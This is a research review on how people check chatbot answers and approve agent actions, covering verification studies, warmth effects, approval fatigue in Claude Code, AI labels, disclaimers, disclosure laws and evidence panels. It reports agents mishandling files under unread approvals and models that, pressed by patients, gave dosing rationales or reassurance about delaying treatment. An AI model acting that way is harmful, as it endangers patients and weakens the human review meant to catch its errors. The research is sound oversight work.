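In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants check a chatbot's answers as much as they liked. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions and saw the chatbot's answer to every one. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, ask the chatbot more questions, or visit any other site, including other chatbots. They agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

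Most participants checked either every answer or none. For each of the six questions, 82 visited at least one non-AI website, while 63 never visited one. Only 54 checked some answers and not others, although 115 later said they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may have meant asking another AI. Almost nobody started from the chatbot's own references, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages participants opened.

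People did not check more often when the chatbot was wrong, which is when checking would have been most useful. They were more likely to visit a non-AI website when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but these judgments were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. People who thought a question was hard also rejected more of the chatbot's right answers.

The best predictor of checking was trust in chatbots. People with high trust were much less likely to visit other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak test of its first answer. Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something people brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had checked six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust. Low trust may therefore have led people to check, checking may have lowered their trust,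 or both.

Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" predicted who got the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but not who checked. This fits the distinction Kubsch (2026) draws in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* between being able to tell a sound claim from an unsound one and being inclined to act on a doubt. Kubsch argues that an assistant's fluent, confident prose weakens that inclination even in people who have the knowledge to judge a claim. If so, a course on how language models work might help people check better without leading them to check more often. Kubsch also expects AI in classrooms to widen the gap between well-prepared and less-prepared students, because some students are more in the habit of checking than others. That prediction is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the habit directly when the AI is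 confidently wrong.

Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants detectably more accurate, probably largely because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it. Searching would presumably help more with a drug dose or a train time.

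People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. They may have been better at searching, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion to check one chatbot with another.

### What warmth changed

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that began each answer with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The other half saw the same facts in a neutral style. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers.

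Warmth made participants more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong (*p* = 0.030). For an otherwise average participant, the fitted model implies a rise from about 35% to 53%, though the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 2 to 33 percentage points. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large (0.66 against 0.72 on the model's log-odds scale) but narrowly missed significance. The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but warmth more likely made people agree with the chatbot in general, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance.

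Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Participants who rejected its answer often chose another wrong one, since two of the three remaining options were wrong. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to believe, and they disagreed about whether it was a good sign. Together with Liao and Sundar's finding about false health advice, this is reasonable evidence that a friendly style can make people accept more errors, even when they can easily use a search engine.

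### How often people open the sources

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed everyday browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025, rather than behaviour in an experiment, where participants know that someone is watching. About 18% of the adults' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages.

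They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the form of the query and people's individual habits. The figures don't show how many errors people accepted. Many searches are for something trivial, and a person who doubts the overview can open one of the ordinary results instead. The researchers also collected the overviews in April, so some may not have matched what people saw in March.

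People open more sources in a laboratory, but still not many. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots in which participants clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Neither rate was higher for any other system. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from a system whose references were less accurate.

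A user who sees a link but doesn't open it learns little about whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy on questions about the news. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them least often, in 84.7% of responses, and was right 93.7% of the time.

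### Work that looks finished

Assistants now produce whole documents, programs and apps, which take longer to check than a single fact. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used a language model to look for 11 kinds of skilled behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% of them produced a piece of work such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

| What users did | Change when Claude produced a piece of work (percentage points) |
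|---|---|
| Made their goal clear | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

When Claude produced something, people gave it more direction at the start and examined the result less. The drops in examination are small, but with this many conversations they are larger than chance would usually produce. They are also surprising, because users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not. Refinement was more common when Claude produced something, so questioning should have been more common too.

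Anthropic offers three explanations. People may treat work as finished because it looks finished. Facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Or people may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The first would be a clear case of polish causing misplaced trust, the second would be a sensible use of time, and the third might mean that people check just as much as usual. Researchers can't tell which explanations apply from conversation records, which contain neither what users did afterwards nor whether the work had errors. The users were also probably more experienced than most, and all had stayed for more than one exchange.

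### Skilled and unskilled users

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined about 21,000 English ChatGPT conversations for errors as well as checking. The users had received free access between May 2023 and July 2025 in exchange for sharing their transcripts. Potts and Sudhof used language models to rate each user's skill from the transcript and to detect signs that the conversation had failed. A failure was "invisible" if the user gave no sign of noticing it, for example if they accepted a wrong answer or left without what they had asked for.

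Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. But the skilled users attempted harder tasks and had far more failures to begin with, which changes the picture:

| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with only invisible failures | 21% | 14% |
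| Conversations with at least one invisible failure | 21% | 26% |

The last two rows follow from the published percentages. The final row adds conversations that the researchers classed as mixed, which presumably contained both visible and invisible failures. By that count, skilled users let a failure pass slightly more often than unskilled ones. Skill seems to help people respond to many more failures, but it doesn't guarantee that they let fewer pass.

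The method also accounts for part of the contrast. The models rated users as skilled if they questioned answers and pushed back, and classed a failure as visible if the user reacted to it. Complaining about an error therefore makes both labels more likely. Nobody asked the users what they had noticed, and in a transcript, a person who sees that an answer is useless and closes the window looks the same as one who believes it.

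### Approving an agent's actions

An *agent* is an assistant that acts for the user, for instance by editing files or running commands. Many agents ask for permission first, so the user can stop a mistake before it does damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

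The 97% approval rate can't establish this by itself. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the total and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. The share of harmful requests that people approve is the important figure, and it can hardly be estimated from a high overall rate.

Programmers' own accounts are more informative. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were hardly more careful about its actions (61% often approved some type without close review, compared with 67% of the others). An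 action can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Some developers may have learned about the risks from their own careless approvals. For most types of action, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions unread more often than other developers did. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

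*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than trust. The requests can also be nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

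Anthropic has responded by making "auto mode", in which Claude works longer without asking, the default on several plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but manual review is a low standard if people rarely read the requests. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent do more work.

### Relying on users to report errors

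Companies learn about some of their assistants' mistakes from complaints and thumbs-down ratings. This works only if people notice the mistakes:

errors reported = errors made × share that users notice × share of noticed errors that users report

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors, and users notice 30% of them and report a tenth of those they notice. The company receives 30 reports. A friendlier, more polished version then makes 1,500 errors, but users notice only 16% of them. At the same reporting rate, the company receives 24 reports. Reports have fallen by a fifth even though errors have risen by half, so a manager who looked only at reports would think the new version was better.

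The numbers are invented, but something similar may have happened at the German university that Hannig and colleagues studied. Users noticed fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot than from ChatGPT, although tests found no evidence that it made fewer errors.

Users' error reports are also unrepresentative. If Potts and Sudhof are roughly right, most reports come from skilled people with hard tasks, so a company that fixed only what users complained about would neglect the simple questions of people who accept whatever they get. The most persuasive errors would be the least likely to be reported. To estimate the true error rate, someone has to check a random sample of all answers against the facts.

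Requiring a user's approval is a safeguard with a similar weakness. A log entry records that a person clicked "approve", but not whether she read the request or could have understood it. A company could test how carefully users review requests by inserting harmless ones that they ought to reject and counting how many they approve.

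## AI labels, disclaimers and disclosure laws

Many chat windows carry a small line telling users to check important information. Like an "approve" button, it leaves the checking to the user and doesn't show whether she did any. Such notices often go under the name of transparency, which covers three different disclosures:

- The speaker is a machine ("AI-generated").
- The machine can be wrong ("ChatGPT can make mistakes").
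- A specific claim has specific support, such as a passage in a source.

Most disclosure laws require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and most disclaimers warn only in general terms that it can make mistakes. Neither helps a reader decide which answers to trust, because the reader can only do that by looking at the support for each claim.

### Labels that identify a machine

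*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half had been rewritten by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, whether the headlines were true or false. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

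The AI label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings slightly, by 2.66 percentage points. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33, so participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". Without labels, they rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones.

A second experiment showed why the label made readers sceptical. Some participants read that it meant AI had only polished the text, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. A fourth group read no definition. The label made only the last two groups sceptical. Readers given no definition seem to assume that no person was involved, which would be unfair to a journalist who used AI to tidy a paragraph.

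Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, found a larger gap in trust when a chatbot was compared with an expert. They gave 1,059 people in Germany the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a scientist. Participants rated the scientist more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and found the information more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The information was correct, so the extra doubt about the chatbot did not protect anyone from an error.

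Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, attributed a misleading article on economics to either ChatGPT or "Alex Kennedy". In both of their experiments, the article influenced readers about as much under either attribution. The results are compatible if people compare the chatbot with the alternative author, since a professor has credentials that an unknown Alex Kennedy lacks.

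In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants were better at telling true summaries from fabricated ones under a "Made with AI" banner, but the difference could be due to the summaries' topics. Participants rated each summary from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). With the banner, true summaries scored 6.70 and fabricated ones 5.04. Without it, true summaries scored 5.78 and fabricated ones 6.28. The fabricated text with a banner and the true text without one were both about quantum computing, while all the others in this comparison were about silk or matcha. If people found the quantum texts less believable, that alone could produce the pattern.

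Labels can also increase trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 students at a county high school in Henan, China, in June 2025. The students saw social media posts with AI-generated replies and news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw short labels and one saw longer explanations. The explanation under the pictures also asked readers to "carefully discern".

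A short label on the account that wrote the replies made students trust the account more and feel more willing to talk to it. A short label on the news pictures made students trust the posts less, although they looked at them for longer. A longer explanation under the pictures reduced students' intention to share the news, and they spent less time looking at the posts than students who saw no label.

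With 54 usable questionnaires, three groups and many outcomes, some of these results may be due to chance. The contrast is still plausible, because a label on a chatty account tells students what they are dealing with, while a label on a news picture gives them reason to doubt that the event looked like that or happened at all. The experiment used both real and fake news, but the main comparisons of the labels don't separate the two, so they can't show whether the students became sceptical of the right posts.

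### Warnings that the machine can be wrong

Greussing and colleagues also tested a disclaimer in an experiment with 508 German adults in October 2023, having preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on sunscreen, then read a conversation between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Before the conversation, half of them read a disclaimer that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems.

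The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of the information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. They had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the estimated effect on trust was about half that, so the disclaimer may still have a small effect. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their trust much more strongly than the disclaimer did.

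More than half of the participants (55%) failed a question about whether they had learned anything about ChatAI's data sources, but excluding them did not produce a significant effect either. ChatAI's information was correct, so the disclaimer would have made people doubt a right answer if it had worked as the researchers predicted.

Spearing and colleagues tested whether warnings work against false information, which is a fairer test of their value. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either a control text or a one-sided article arguing for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a 174-word explanation of why AI can be biased or invent things. Others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Participants then rated their trust in AI-generated information and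 their agreement with seven statements about the theory. The researchers used agreement to measure reliance.

The long explanation lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or influence. For the article's influence, the data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

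A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. It added a *debunking*, a note at the end stating that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and summarising the main criticisms of the theory.

| What participants read with the article | General trust in AI | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| A long explanation of AI's faults | Lower | No significant reduction (*p* = 0.071) |
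| A debunking of the article | No significant change | Lower (*p* = 0.008) |
| Both | Lower | Not distinguishable from that of a control text |

The explanation had an estimated effect on reliance of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the debunking. The difference was not significant, so these results don't justify concluding that warnings are useless and corrections work. Using both interventions together worked best, perhaps because the explanation gave readers a reason to doubt and the debunking showed them what to doubt. But a chatbot can't debunk its own mistakes unless something has already detected them.

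Liao and Sundar tested a small warning icon and found that it did not make people more sceptical of false health advice. The best evidence for disclaimers is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment in which 400 people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen helped them rely on the model more appropriately for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, without significantly increasing the time they needed. It did not improve their reliance in the other task, estimating numbers from images.

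The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same experiment, citing it as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems too harsh for the LSAT task, where behaviour did change. Less encouragingly, people's confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model.

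### The effect of a warning on every answer

A warning that appears under every answer can't show a reader which answers are wrong. It is equally common under right and wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio, which measures its value as evidence in Bayes' rule, is 1. A reader can still learn from it that the assistant makes more mistakes than she thought, in which case her odds that each answer is right fall by the same factor.

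Suppose a user gives one answer 9 to 1 odds of being correct and another 3 to 1. If a warning divides her odds by three, they fall to 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, or 75% and 50%. She trusts both answers less but still ranks them in the same order, so her AUC doesn't change.

What changes is how many answers she accepts. Suppose that right answers seem somewhat more believable to her than wrong ones, by half a standard deviation on average, and that she accepts anything above a certain level of believability. A warning makes her raise that level by half a standard deviation:

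| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90.3% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.8% | 61.8% |
| Discrimination (points) | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If a user accepts nearly every answer an AI assistant gives, she accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. A disclaimer that makes her more sceptical can widen the gap between those rates, which raises her discrimination score. This may partly explain why a disclaimer can improve reliance in an experiment without giving anyone new information about individual answers. The same warning could lower the score of a user who was already sceptical.

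Whether the warning helps a user depends on how often the assistant is wrong, as it does with randomly placed hedges. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the warning keeps her from accepting 85 wrong answers but makes her reject about 58 more right ones. If only 5% are wrong, it keeps her from accepting 8 or 9 wrong answers but makes her reject about 109 more right ones. This trade-off makes such a warning harder to justify as assistants become more accurate.

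*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some participants received lessons about generative AI, and then all of them judged whether online news was true. The lessons made people more likely to call news false, but did not improve their ability to tell true stories from false ones.

Disclaimers could in principle be more useful if a model added them only when its answer was risky. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented cases of eye trouble. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers to a case that contained a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so a missing disclaimer was not a reliable sign that an answer was safe.

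### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that disclaimers were disappearing from medical answers. The researchers put 500 common patient questions to 17 language models, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

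The figures for the first year, which had the most disclaimers, come from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its disclaimers were badly distributed, appearing in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. A patient asking it whether two medicines were safe together would hardly ever have seen one.

The researchers report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models don't match the 2025 figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%.

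Their definition also excluded advice to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the 2025 study, explicitly or urgently advised seeing a doctor in 89% of its answers.

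The largest and most recent count covers both kinds of statement. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. According to the language model that classified them, 85% recommended a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer. (Human coders were stricter about what counted as a recommendation, and found one in 74% of the answers they checked.) The researchers saw no clear pattern by company or generation. These are the figures for questions in which people described their own symptoms:

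| Model | Recommended a professional | Stated that it was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Most models have stopped describing their own limits, or never did, while nearly all refer patients to someone else. The referral is probably more useful to a patient than a statement of limits, since it gives her a next step. But because it appears in almost every answer, she can't tell from it whether her own case is serious. The urgency of the wording is more informative, because all four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more urgent.

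The models' answers also depended on who was asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case from the perspective of a clinician, a relative and the patient. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to relatives and patients, but in 66% of answers to clinicians.

Results for images are harder to reconcile. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in only 1% or 2% of the answers that late-2024 versions gave about chest X-rays and skin photographs. Both studies looked for explicit statements of the model's limits, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, the version of the model or how the researchers accessed it. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 82.8% of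 text answers about back pain had a disclaimer, but only 28% of answers about images did. A percentage for "medical disclaimers" therefore means little unless the task is also given.

A company that checks only whether an answer contains a warning can miss unsafe advice. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests what models do when a patient presses them over several messages to accept a dangerous belief. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended professional care, then gave the patient conditional permission, a dosing rationale or reassurance about delaying treatment.

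### What the laws require

The main disclosure laws are about identifying the machine.

| Rule | What companies must disclose | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That a person is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled. Minors get this notice regardless, with a reminder at least every three hours by default | 1 January 2026 |
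| New York's companion law | That the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that | 5 November 2025 |
| China's labelling rules | That content is AI-generated | September 2025 |

Article 50 also requires developers to put machine-readable marks in generated text, pictures and sound. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers more time to do this for generators already on the market. The proposal did not change the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

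The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI may change little for ordinary use of a well-known assistant. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows what it is, so the exception for obvious cases is likely to apply. The notice matters more when a company uses a model under a human name on a customer service page or on the phone.

The Act separately requires publishers to disclose when text that informs the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption fits the evidence well, because Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human supervision, and an article that must carry the label will usually have had none. The label may still lower belief in true articles, since it shows how a text was made and not whether it is accurate.

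As more people turn to AI for companionship and therapy, California and New York want companies to remind users that the chatbots aren't real, Milwaukee Public Media (2026) reported. In an opinion article described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot don't need the information, and that isolated users could find the reminders distressing. They want companies to word and time reminders carefully rather than drop them altogether.

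Their article makes an argument but doesn't test three-hour reminders, and none of the label experiments above tested repeated notices in a long conversation either. Some evidence is consistent with their doubt. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but human-like design still made it seem more human to them. In the Chinese school, a label made students more willing to talk to the machine. A reminder could still help a child who has lost track of the difference between a chatbot and a person, or prompt someone to stop for the night. California's reminder to minors must also suggest a break, which serves a purpose whatever the child believes about the machine.

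China has gone further in regulating human-like services. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them again if they show signs of dependence, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. Unlike a fixed notice, the reminder about dependence responds to the user's behaviour. It might reach the people who need it if the company can recognise them, which requires monitoring how they talk.

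None of these duties requires a company to warn that an answer may be wrong. Companies add that warning voluntarily, and it may help them in a dispute as much as it helps the user. US consumer protection law limits how much the warning can protect them. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy on deception, fine print may not be enough to correct a more prominent misleading claim. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and in 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

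A California law, AB 489, applies the same idea to medicine. Since January 2026, it has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Removing a false cue seems more promising than adding a disclaimer to it, because removal doesn't depend on the user reading anything.

The law could also hold companies responsible for the content itself. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law determines who is responsible for a doctor's harmful advice, but no equivalent covers chatbots. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for their users' posts extends to chatbot answers. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers.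 The order is preliminary and contested, and it concerned damage to reputation rather than health. But it made the company responsible for correcting the error, which a disclaimer leaves to the reader.

### Honesty and consent

A label can be worth having even if it never helps anyone spot a wrong answer. People have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, and a company that hides this is deceiving them even if its advice is good. Greussing and colleagues found that trust stayed the same, but on this view their most worrying result is that so many people failed the question about what they had been told, because a notice doesn't inform people who overlook it.

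*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants revealed more personal information to a chatbot, and found it more emotionally supportive, when they believed it was human. Some of them might have shared less if they had known where the information was going. A human listener can feel bound to keep a secret, while a chatbot's transcript may go to a company's servers, and users can't consider that difference if they don't know they're talking to a chatbot.

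The same result shows a drawback of disclosure. If people feel less supported once they know that the listener is a machine, an honest label takes away some comfort. That could justify omitting the label only if users' feelings were all that mattered. Consent that depends on a false belief is not worth much, and people who think they are confiding in a human cannot decide whether the comfort is worth the loss of privacy.

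This argument supports a clear notice at the start, before the user reveals anything. It gives less support to a reminder every three hours for an adult who already knows she is talking to an AI, and none to an error warning that nobody reads. It also changes the test of success to whether users can correctly state what they are talking to and what happens to their words. A company could pass that test without changing how much people trust its answers.

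## Interface designs that help users judge accuracy

An interface could help people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of only warning them about every answer. The time and effort it requires also matter, because users can ignore a panel or click through a prompt that slows them down.

### Displaying the evidence

Zhang and colleagues designed a panel that sits beside a text and shows how many of its claims have support, such as "5/5". They call the measure behind it *Provenance Density*. A program calculates it in five steps:

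1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. The program searches the web for each claim and keeps the top three results.
3. It gives each result a weight, which is the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's key names that appear in the search snippet. Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia and government pages, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others.
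4. It combines the weights into an evidence score between 0 and 1.
5. It has the model answer the same question five times and compares the ten possible pairs of answers. The more pairs contradict each other, the lower the final score.

The full formula is:

score = share of pairs without a contradiction × tanh[(1/5) × sum over claims of (sum of the claim's weights)^1.2]

The function tanh keeps the result below 1 however much evidence there is. If a text makes four claims, and for each one the program finds a Wikipedia page with all the key names (weight 1) and an ordinary site with half of them (weight 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 0.06), the evidence score is 0.70. If the answers contradict each other in three of the ten pairs, the final score is 0.49.

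The formula has some weaknesses. A page that debunks a claim contains the same names as one that supports it, so both can count as evidence for the claim. The program also adds up the claims instead of averaging them. Four more well-supported claims would raise the evidence score in the example to 0.94, while four unsupported ones would leave it at 0.70. A long text with many fabrications could outscore a short text with none.

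Zhang and colleagues tested the panel separately from the formula by setting its display by hand, so that it always showed strong support for true texts and none for fabricated ones. In the same experiment as the "Made with AI" banner, each of the 81 participants also rated one text with the panel, again from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). With this idealised signal, true texts scored 8.08 and fabricated ones 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points, compared with 1.66 for the banner. The only fabricated text with a panel was about matcha, so the topic may have affected the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

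The real score did much worse. The researchers calculated it for 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, 41 of which GPT-4o judged to be wrong. Its AUC was 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), barely better than guessing. The evidence score alone had an AUC of 0.470, probably because many web pages repeat popular misconceptions. Consistency alone did best, at 0.601, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

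Suppose a company turned such a score into a "verified" badge that appeared on 80% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, which also gives an AUC of 0.535. If 80% of all answers are right, the badge should raise a user's confidence only from 80% to about 81%. In the experiment, a high score on the panel raised the average rating of true texts from 5.78 to 8.08. If people reacted as strongly to the badge, they would be badly overconfident. The badge could mislead them more than elegant formatting does, because it looks like the result of a fact-check.

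Zhang and colleagues recognise this and describe their result as an upper bound on what the panel can do. They recommend testing how people react to high scores on false texts. The score took 17 to 26 seconds to calculate, so they suggest running the check in the background.

A company could instead show users the evidence and let them judge it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They paid people to check sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI assistant helped by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Only 60.5% of its verdicts on these sentences were right.

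| What people saw | Correct ratings when the assistant's verdict was right | Correct ratings when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The quotations helped people when the verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. If undecided ratings count as mistakes, the gap between how often people agreed with right verdicts and how often they agreed with wrong ones grew from about 33 points to 43. Adding the reasoning and the verdict produced the most correct ratings when the assistant was right, but it also led people to repeat the assistant's errors.

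In a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at checking, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, made people less accurate than giving them no help. The participants were also paid to check facts, whereas most chatbot users open few sources. Kim and colleagues found that participants opened sources 63.8% of the time when thinking aloud for a researcher, but only 25.8% of the time in an online experiment.

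### Reminders to check

A reminder is simpler to build than an evidence panel. *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants saw screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel and one about sleep. Half of them saw each answer with source labels and a short note saying that it might be incomplete and recommending that they check authoritative sources.

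| | Plain interface | Safety interface |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |
| Mental effort (0 to 10) | 3.96 | 3.56 |

The safety interface increased people's intention to check the answer and slightly reduced how trustworthy they found the chatbot. It did not significantly change their intention to rely on the answer. The difference in how many people opened the source information narrowly missed significance after adjustment (*p* = 0.07). The design seems to have burdened users little, since they understood the answers equally well and reported no more effort.

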